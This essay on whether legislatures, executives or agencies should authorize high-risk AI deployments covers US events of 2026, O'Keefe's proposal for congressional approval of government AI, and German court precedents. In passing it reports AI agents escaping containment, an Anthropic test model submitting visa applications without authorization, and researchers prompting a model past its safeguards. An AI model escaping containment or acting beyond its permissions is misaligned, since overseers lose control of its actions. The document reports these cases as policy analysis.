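# Should legislatures have to approve each deployment of high-risk AI systems?

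## Who decides today whether a frontier AI system is deployed

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use. Ordinary software needs no outside permission to be deployed, and developers have traditionally treated AI the same way. As AI systems have become more capable, and some of them dangerous if misused, lawmakers, companies and researchers have begun to argue over whether the decision should stay with the developer. The three main alternatives are a vote by the legislature on each deployment, a decision by the executive within limits the legislature has set in advance, and a decision by an expert agency.

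Most of the argument concerns frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A system can stop qualifying within months as more capable ones appear. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models. A system consists of a model, which is the trained network, plus whatever the company adds to it, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so two quite different systems can use the same model.

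In the ordinary sense, a high-risk AI system is one whose use could cause severe or irreversible harm, such as a system that could help an attacker shut down a power grid. The European Union's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, mainly for listed uses such as hiring, exam scoring, border control and policing. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk under the Act, while a frontier model that is very good at breaking into computers falls under a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The question of who should authorize deployment concerns high-risk systems in the ordinary sense.

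There are three kinds of deployment. Public release, the familiar kind, lets anyone, or any paying customer, use the system. Internal use means the company that built the system applies it to its own code and research, perhaps long before customers can use it. Government use ranges from benefits offices to the military, and OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. Nearly all the public disputes of 2026 were about release. A rule that covers only release still lets a company use its most capable system internally.

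### Three ways to authorize a deployment

Case-by-case authorization forbids an activity until the legislature votes to allow that particular instance. Apartment owners follow a similar rule when they must all vote before any one of them removes a load-bearing wall, and the wall stays if they never meet. For AI, this would keep each new frontier system off the market until the legislature passed a measure permitting it, so delay would have the same effect as refusal.

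A standing mandate is a law that allows a whole class of actions within stated limits, without a new vote each time. Similarly, an employee with a company credit card can book any hotel under the spending limit and needs the boss's approval only to exceed it. The legislature writes the limits once, and the executive then decides what to do within them. How well the arrangement works depends heavily on how well the legislature wrote the limits.

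With agency delegation, a law leaves the decision on each case to an expert regulator. Driver licensing works this way. Legislators decided that nobody may drive without a license, but an examiner decides whether each applicant gets one. Every case still gets its own decision, as it would under a legislative vote, but specialists make it under rules written by the legislature and the agency.

### Where the developer decides, and what it must disclose

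In most of the world, the developer alone decides when a frontier AI system is ready and releases it. China is the main exception. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Elsewhere, the law has mostly added disclosure requirements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates frontier developers but gives the state no power to refuse a release. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert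 the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Unusually, the act also covers internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in it. A company that breaks these rules faces fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature first passed also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature dropped that prohibition in negotiations.

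The EU AI Act has the most force of the three. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a provider that has met its duties does not need anyone's approval to launch.

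Under all three laws, the company still makes the initial decision whether to deploy a system. The laws change what outsiders know about a deployment and the consequences a company faces for hiding something.

### The United States in 2026

No federal statute governs the release of frontier models, though several bills are before Congress. In 2026 the executive branch instead took a series of actions, which began after Anthropic announced in April that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

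The administration drafted an executive order in May, shelved it, and issued a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Some officials had earlier compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press found that both the draft and the final text ruled this out. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary framework and a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government.

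Section 3(c) of the order, a widely quoted disclaimer, states that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 leaves intact the powers that other laws give to federal departments.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had heavy safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The directive could cover people in the United States because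 American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both systems off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same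 demonstration. The company had an interest in playing the finding down, but if its account is right, the government withdrew a product over a capability that Anthropic's competitors were already selling.

The government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both systems on June 30. Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision to lift the controls on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger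 that controlled technology ends up with the wrong people. Lutnick also wrote, according to Fortune (2026), that the two weeks of work had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but other developers cannot tell from either phrase what standard they would have to meet.

While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners received access and that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the government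 was approving access one customer at a time. In its launch announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

More testing followed at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which OpenAI set for July 9. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies."

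The voluntary framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August, but the administration decided not to publish it. The order had classified the cyber test but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official told reporters the administration still did not have to "broadcast" the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that on August 4 officials took a wider group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, through the finished text, and that those present agreed to it.

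Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. It does not cover open models, which developers publish for anyone to download. During a 30-day review before release, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it, so the review affects internal use as well as release. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The list of "trusted partners" who get a model early is also secret.

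In the autumn the emphasis moved from releases to incidents. On September 29 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that he has called "morally binding". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order using the term "Super Intelligence". A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, followed in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

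The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. So far it has demanded that developers report trouble quickly and fix it. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques that get around a model's safeguards). The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. In early December, the Force had still not made its recommendations on incident reporting, according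 to Wasinger and Yang (2026) in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

### Licensing without a statute?

Critics say this sequence amounts to a license requirement that Congress never passed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of this administration, makes the argument at greatest length. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the combination does, because the executive sets a secret standard, chooses who gets early access and influences when the public gets a model, and because after June 12 every developer knew what could happen to a company that fell out with the government. On this reading, OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The think tank also worries about favoritism, since under secret rules one political party's national committee could become a "trusted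 partner" before an election while the other did not.

The administration says it has no licensing system. Its order disclaims one, testing is voluntary, and companies choose their own release dates. Vance has presented the policy as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

That account is at least formally correct for GPT-5.6, since the White House made a request and OpenAI agreed. The claim that OpenAI agreed because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic is an inference, though a fairly natural one. The account does not fit Fable and Mythos. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, the notice stated that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, which means one had been required for the previous eighteen days.

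The critics also overstate one point, because export controls do rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But Congress wrote it to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and it contains no test for whether an AI model is safe enough for the public. It also exempts decisions made under it from the usual federal requirements of public notice and the usual route to court review. An administration that uses this law gets a very strong power over deployment with few of the procedures that normally come with a licensing system.

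Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept some government power to restrict AI models. Anthropic complied with an order it thought mistaken, and in its June 12 statement it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Center for American Progress says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

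## The case for a legislative vote on each deployment

The fullest argument for a legislative vote on each deployment concerns the government's own use of AI. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes that Congress approve individual AI systems before the executive branch uses them in the work it could most easily abuse, such as criminal investigation. The proposal doesn't cover commercial releases. If it had been law in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could still have launched Fable and GPT-5.6 without a vote in Congress, but the FBI would have needed Congress's approval before using either one to decide whom to investigate.

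### How the approval would work

Congress would begin with a single statute listing what O'Keefe calls Protected Use Cases, which are government functions where abuse would threaten the constitutional order and remedies after the fact are weak. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home, but does not attempt a full list. The list would have to be short, because Congress could not seriously debate even a tenth of the government's uses of AI. The government's own inventory held 3,611 in April 2026, about half of them in operation or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

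The same statute would ban AI from performing the listed functions unless another law allowed it. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits federal employees from spending more than Congress has appropriated.

Congress would make two standing exceptions. One is for classes of AI unlikely to displace officials on a large scale, such as programs built for a single task. The other is for testing and development, since an agency cannot precisely describe to Congress a system it has not yet built. The testing exception looks like the weak point, because an agency could run a "pilot" on real suspects for years. O'Keefe acknowledges this danger and calls it a manageable drafting problem, but he does not offer a definition of testing and development.

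Congress would also fund prototypes generously, partly so that vendors would take part despite the risk of a no vote. During development, agencies would brief the relevant committees and ask them which tests to run. When a system was ready, the president would send Congress a report on the model, its safeguards, test results, users and purposes. Congress would negotiate, amend the proposal and pass an ordinary law, which requires both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. The law would exempt only that system from the ban.

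O'Keefe's main example is a system that combines information the government can already obtain lawfully, including purchased data, intelligence, security camera footage and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of previously unnoticed crimes. It would also let a malicious government investigate its opponents and ignore its allies. Defendants find it very hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

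He describes what laws approving a deployment could contain, but does not write one for this system. The table below applies those elements to the example, with invented limits.

| Part of the law | What it might say |
|---|---|
| System | Names the model and version, and the safeguards around it |
| Data | Allows records that agencies already hold; excludes data bought from brokers |
| Users | One named unit of the Justice Department; no White House staff |
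| Purposes | Fraud against federal programs; no searches that start from a person's name |
| Reports | Quarterly figures to Congress on whom the system flagged and whom prosecutors charged, by party registration |
| Changes | Security fixes and interface changes allowed; new data sources or new crimes need a new law |
| Scale | Two judicial districts in the first year |
| End | Approval lapses after two years, or at once if the department breaks a condition |

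The rule against starting from a name probably matters most, because a prosecutor who wants to ruin an opponent begins with the person and then looks for a crime. The Justice Department could adopt all of these limits as internal policy tomorrow, but it could drop them the day after. Once they are in a statute, the department needs another law to remove them.

### Why general rules might not be enough

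Congress could write limits like these once, for all government AI, and let agencies deploy whatever complies. O'Keefe still wants general rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes an earlier proposal by him and his colleagues, under which a government system in a high-risk domain would need certification that it follows the law well enough. The paper adds that full approval regimes may be too onerous in some cases. O'Keefe now thinks that obedience to the law is not enough, because the law always has gaps that clever AI systems will be good at finding. A system trained to follow the law can still use these loopholes, since doing so is legal.

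The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, under way when he wrote, lends this some support. It was partly about the phrase "all lawful use", and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) that lawfulness is only a minimum requirement. A use can be lawful even when the safeguards and technical standards around it are inadequate.

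But the argument from gaps is not enough to support O'Keefe's conclusion. Congress would also write the approving law before the system is deployed, so that law would have gaps too, though presumably fewer, since it would deal with one existing system. A general rule could also address some of the dangers in his example. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to close the loopholes that let the government buy bulk data from brokers, which would restrict every system of this kind at once. An expert agency that examined each system could also fill gaps just as well as Congress. The best reason to prefer Congress is that the agency would answer to the president whose power is in question.

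O'Keefe's second argument is that judging a particular system is much easier than specifying a good one. AI companies train their models on documents that mix firm prohibitions with descriptions of good character. Senators already assess good character in nominees by looking at what they have done, though no statute could define it for a machine. Congress can also judge whether the tests on a particular system were adequate, even though it cannot say in advance which tests every future system must pass.

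This seems right, but a model differs from a nominee in one important way. A nominee has decades of history and remains the same person after the vote, while a model may be a few months old and the vendor may soon want to replace it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos. O'Keefe would let the approving law permit routine changes, but a new underlying model is hardly routine, so the government would have to either keep using an old one or go back to Congress.

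### The check that officials provide

O'Keefe's strongest argument is that AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants who now limit what a president can do. They have their own values, must obey the law and may face prosecution under a later president. Some refuse unlawful orders, and others delay or talk to the press. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that insiders exposed, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. An AI system built for obedience and secrecy would not refuse, delay or talk to the press. It could also do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so one badly designed system could do far more damage than one bad official. Rozenshtein told Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, that AI of the next three to five years could massively increase the president's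 control over the executive branch.

In a recent example of the human check, several South Korean military commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* by the research group Forethought.

In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT to choose federal grants to cancel and adopted its answers wholesale, ending more than 1,400 grants. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, the user asked the chatbot to discriminate, and it did. That fits O'Keefe's fear, but the people involved did not refuse either. Their exchanges with the chatbot showed the discriminatory motive so plainly that the records helped a court find the cuts unconstitutional. Forethought points out more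 generally that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they leave records that other systems can search. O'Keefe's scheme would probably not have stopped the cuts, since canceling grants is not among the functions he suggests protecting.

Congress would also consent only once, before the system started work, while an official can refuse at any moment. So the vote makes up for losing that check only if the approving law requires a substitute, such as complete logs that outsiders can obtain. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically and how Congress could judge the safety of a proposed system at all.

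### How good are the precedents?

The title of O'Keefe's article refers to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. He argues that if a few AI systems come to do nearly all the work of a department, their design will matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge. However, the approval he proposes would be considerably harder to get than a confirmation. The Senate confirms nominees on its own by a simple majority, while his procedure would need both chambers and the president, and most bills have also needed 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster.

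O'Keefe takes the default ban from the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, lets the president decide when to send troops without a vote each time. Posse Comitatus is therefore a good precedent for the ban but a poor one for requiring a vote on each deployment. Germany's rule that parliament must approve each armed mission abroad is a closer precedent for the votes, though O'Keefe does not cite it.

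### A gridlocked Congress

No one appears to have published a reply to O'Keefe's article by early December 2026, but he raises the most serious objection himself. Congress is unpopular, polarized and often unable to pass anything, and its members are not experts on AI. If the government had to wait for their consent, it could be unable to use AI where AI would help.

He calls the concern reasonable but thinks the alternative is worse, because he cannot see how an AI-run executive turns out well without much closer oversight from Congress. As precedents for detailed control, he notes that early Congresses fixed exact numbers of troops and even their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defense purchases.

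O'Keefe's practical remedy is a new Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), similar to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until it lost its funding. He does not want Congress to rely on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, because it belongs to the executive branch, which would be asking for approval. CAIRO would have some shared nonpartisan staff, plus separate majority and minority staffs so that each party had experts it trusted. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. The staff would run some tests of their own and critique those run by agencies and outside evaluators. Members could try out prototypes in a secure setting, and staff with security clearances would handle classified systems.

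CAIRO would help with ignorance but not much with gridlock, and O'Keefe concedes that these resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber." A better defense, which he does not quite make, is that the harm from gridlock depends on what happens in the meantime. If Congress never voted on the prosecution system, human prosecutors would keep working as they do now, which most people could accept. Delaying a system that protects hospitals from cyberattacks would be more harmful because the attacks would continue, which is a good reason to keep such systems off the protected list.

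Gridlock is a bigger problem for the first statute, because the executive can deploy what it likes until Congress passes the ban. Congress has failed to pass even a narrower ban. The *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* would have applied O'Keefe's structure to one technology, barring federal biometric surveillance without explicit statutory authorization. It was at least the sponsors' third attempt. An earlier version never left committee, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021) reported when they reintroduced the bill.

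In 2020 Vermont barred its police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorized it, and the next year the legislature passed an exception for cases of child sexual exploitation. The Vermont Legislature's page on *H.195 (Act 17)* (2021) shows that the governor approved the exception on May 4, less than three months after the first committee meeting on February 12. This was an easy case, though, because Vermont is a small state and hardly anyone opposes the exception's purpose.

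A Congress that is not gridlocked could also be a problem. If the president's party controls both chambers, it might approve the system O'Keefe fears. He and his coauthors admit that partisanship drives Congress more than any wish to defend its own powers. The minority would still see the proposal and could have its own experts examine it in public, but it would probably lose the vote.

Some reformers ask only that the legislature be notified. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that the executive tell a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon. They compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that, at most, only the American congressional intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today. British, French and Australian committees can see secret material, but the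 law generally bars them from examining operations in progress.

American law on military operations also relies mostly on notice after the fact. The Defense Department must tell Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive operation, such as a raid to capture a particular person, and a similar rule covers sensitive cyber operations. The department also briefs Congress on its cyber operations every quarter. For classified systems, then, a vote before each deployment would be a very large change from current practice.

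### Would the arguments cover a commercial product?

O'Keefe does not claim that they would, and his institute, LawAI, proposes different measures for private developers. After several AI agents escaped their containment, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, more visibility into internal deployments and well-defined government powers to respond.

The two arguments about rules apply fairly well to AI. Nobody can list in advance every way to misuse a general-purpose model, and officials will find it easier to judge a finished model than to specify a safe one. Both arguments support reviewing each case, but not necessarily by a legislature. When the government wants to use an AI system, any executive agency that approved it would belong to the same branch as the user. When a company wants to sell one, the agency is already separate from the company, but it may not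 be fully independent because an administration can favor its friends in the industry, as the Center for American Progress fears.

Most of the argument about officials does not apply to companies, because they cannot arrest anyone and their customers can leave. But Forethought notes that companies, like governments, have always needed large numbers of people to get things done, and that AI may remove this need for the leaders of both. This is a reason to worry more about how a company uses its most capable system internally than about what it sells. Forethought still considers governments a special case because of their size and their monopoly on legitimate violence.

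The precedents do not apply to private companies either. The Senate confirms cabinet secretaries but has no say over who runs OpenAI. A company can also claim speech and property rights against the state, whereas an agency has no right to any particular tool. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that all public power must be authorized by the people it governs, including the power algorithms now exercise over matters such as welfare and legal status. That principle could cover a private product used to decide who gets benefits, but it is hard to apply to a coding assistant. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agency needs explicit authority from Congress to restrict access to private models. Congress could grant that authority in one statute without voting on individual models.

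No bill in Congress, even the most restrictive, appears to put individual model releases to a vote. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required the federal government to approve AI products before release. Congress would vote to lift the ban nationwide, and the executive branch would presumably approve individual products. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, but considers it unlikely to pass.

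The closest proposal to a vote on each commercial transaction concerns chip exports. The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Department approved and Congress passed a joint resolution, which goes through both chambers and then to the president, as a bill does. Representative Ami Bera, a supporter, said that such decisions should not happen "unilaterally behind closed doors", according to the South Asian Herald. The American Institute of Physics bill tracker lists five Democratic cosponsors, no Republicans and no action since the bill was introduced in August 2025.

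A rival bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would reverse the default by letting a chip export go ahead unless Congress blocked it within 30 days through a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The committee passed this version 42 to 2 in January 2026, the legal site Lawfare reported. In July, Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

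The two bills had different sponsors, so the default may not explain why one moved and the other stalled. Still, lawmakers seem more willing to give themselves the power to block a sale than to require their approval for each one. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Say no to veto* (2026), criticized even the OVERWATCH Act for adding gridlock to export controls. That criticism applies much more to the earlier bill, because under OVERWATCH a deadlocked Congress could delay a sale by a month but not stop it.

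The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have Congress vote on changes to the kinds of AI model it covers, but not on individual deployments. The bill would forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have to give the department whatever it asked for, including the model itself, but would not have to pass the tests. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, which would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

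## The case for a standing mandate set by statute

Instead of voting on every deployment, a legislature can make the basic choice once, in a standing mandate, and leave individual cases to the executive. The statute can set limits, require regular reports to the legislature, and set an end date for the permission.

Supporters can say that this arrangement gives each decision to the people best placed to make it. Elected members have the best claim to decide whether a benefit is worth a certain risk, because that is a question of values. Whether a particular model's safeguards work is a question of fact, and the answer can change within weeks, as it did with Fable in June 2026. A single statute also treats companies alike, while a vote on each product would encourage every company to lobby for its own product and against its rivals'. And a deadlocked legislature does less damage because the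 rule it has already passed stays in force, though a bad rule would stay in force just as easily.

### The Kalkar decision

The clearest legal statement of this position comes from a German case about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A fast breeder produces more fuel than it uses, and that fuel is plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn the permit.

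Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 had no separate criteria for fast breeders. It let the authorities license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology." A local court rejected a farmer's claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster thought the act was too vague for such a dangerous technology. According to the abstract *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the Münster court held in August 1977 that the licensing section violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it covered fast breeders. The court thought Parliament had to write more concrete criteria itself, and it referred the question to the constitutional court.

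The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), usually called Kalkar I, upheld the act. The judges agreed with Münster that, under the German doctrine of essential matters, the legislature must make the crucial decisions itself rather than leave them to officials. Whether a matter is essential depends on the subject and on how deeply the rules affect people, especially their basic rights. The court held that the choice to allow nuclear energy and the rules for licensing reactors were both essential. But parliament had settled both when it passed the act, which covered fast breeders along with other reactors. It did not also have to declare that it accepted the risks of breeders in particular.

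Voters directly elect only the members of parliament, but the court rejected the idea that parliament must therefore make every fundamental decision. The constitution also gives major decisions to other bodies, which have democratic legitimacy of their own.

The court addressed vagueness by comparing three standards that a legislature can write into a safety law. The last column of the table adds what each could mean for AI.

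| Standard | What officials must find out | Possible meaning for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognized technical rules | What most practitioners accept | The tests that most developers already run |
| State of the art | What the best current practice is, even if it is not yet generally accepted | The strongest safeguards that any developer uses |
| State of science and technology | What current research shows to be necessary | Every precaution that research shows to be necessary, even if no developer has managed to build it |

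The Atomic Energy Act used the third and most demanding standard. Under it, the authorities must refuse a license if research shows that a precaution is necessary but nobody can yet build it. The court considered this open wording safer than a detailed list, because fixed rules would soon fall behind the technology and hold back better protection. It also thought officials were better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. Officials could accept a small remaining risk, but the worse the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be.

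The court added that the constitution might oblige parliament to review its original decision if new developments called that decision into question. It also held that all state bodies must try to recognize dangers early. BMUV's *Constitution and Laws*, the German environment ministry's overview of nuclear law, still quotes this duty.

Much of this reasoning applies to AI, since a legislature that listed specific tests for frontier models would have to keep rewriting the list. But an open standard constrains officials less when the science behind it is unsettled. Engineers could calculate how a reactor vessel would respond to a given pressure, while researchers still disagree about which tests show that an AI system is safe. A law that tied AI deployment to the state of science might therefore leave officials free to decide almost anything.

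The court also did not object that parliament had not yet examined breeder technology, because Kalkar was only a prototype and a decision on industrial use would not come before the 1990s. An AI company can offer a new model to millions of people on the day it launches, so the prototype argument fits a limited preview, such as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, much better than a public release.

Kalkar I established that parliament could make the basic choice once and did not have to vote on each reactor, although the Bundestag, the lower house, chose to vote on Kalkar as well. Every German reactor still needed its own license from the authorities, so the case supports delegation to an expert agency about as well as it supports a standing mandate.

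### The Pershing judgment

Six years later the same court accepted a much looser mandate. In November 1983 the West German government gave the United States final consent to station Pershing II nuclear missiles and cruise missiles on German soil. The Greens in the Bundestag argued that this needed its own law. They told the court that a Pershing II could reach targets as far away as Moscow in 12 to 14 minutes, and that such short warning times encouraged governments to automate their decisions about using the missiles.

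The Greens lost by seven votes to one in a ruling the court has published in English as *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984). The judges accepted that Germany had transferred sovereign powers by letting its allies decide when to fire missiles from its territory, and that such a transfer requires a law. But they held that parliament had already passed the necessary laws in 1955, when it approved Germany's entry into NATO and the presence of allied troops. Those laws did not mention missiles of this kind, but the court thought detailed provisions on weapons and strategy would have gone out of date very quickly. It held that only a fundamental change in the alliance's program would need a new law. Since NATO was still a defensive alliance, the 1955 laws covered even weapons that changed the strategic situation.

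The doctrine of essential matters did not help the Greens, because the constitution lists the foreign policy acts that need a law, and the court refused to add others just because they were important. The Bundestag could still question the government, use its control of the budget or elect a new chancellor. It had debated the missiles and approved them on November 22, 1983, though not by passing a law.

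Justice Mahrenholz objected in dissent, and his objection applies to any open-ended mandate for a fast-moving technology. On the majority's reading, he wrote, the parliament of 1955 had given permission for an indefinite time, in every conceivable political situation, for weapons that nobody could then imagine. That permission now covered Pershing missiles and might later cover neutron bombs. He also denied that the government had needed to act quickly, since weapons and strategy develop over years and parliament would have had time to pass a law. The Bundestag also could not undo the consent by electing a new chancellor.

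AI develops faster than missiles did, which weakens his point about time but strengthens the rest of the objection. Within two or three years, a mandate for AI could cover systems that legislators never imagined when they passed it, while the NATO laws were almost thirty years old.

The Atomic Energy Act set much stricter limits than the 1955 laws. It required operators to meet a demanding safety standard, and a neighbor could go to court over it. The 1955 laws required only that the government stay within the purposes of a defensive alliance, and the court would not review its assessment of the risks unless it was manifestly arbitrary. A German law on commercial AI would probably have to meet the stricter test, because it would affect people's basic rights at home, while an ally's military AI on German soil might come under the looser one. The Bundestag's research service was still consulting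 the 1984 ruling in 2024, after Germany and the United States announced plans to station long-range American weapons in Germany.

### Keeping control after delegating

A legislature has several ways to keep control of a power it has delegated. A sunset clause ends the permission on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The legislature can also repeal or narrow the law before that date, or keep the law and disapprove a particular decision the executive has made under it.

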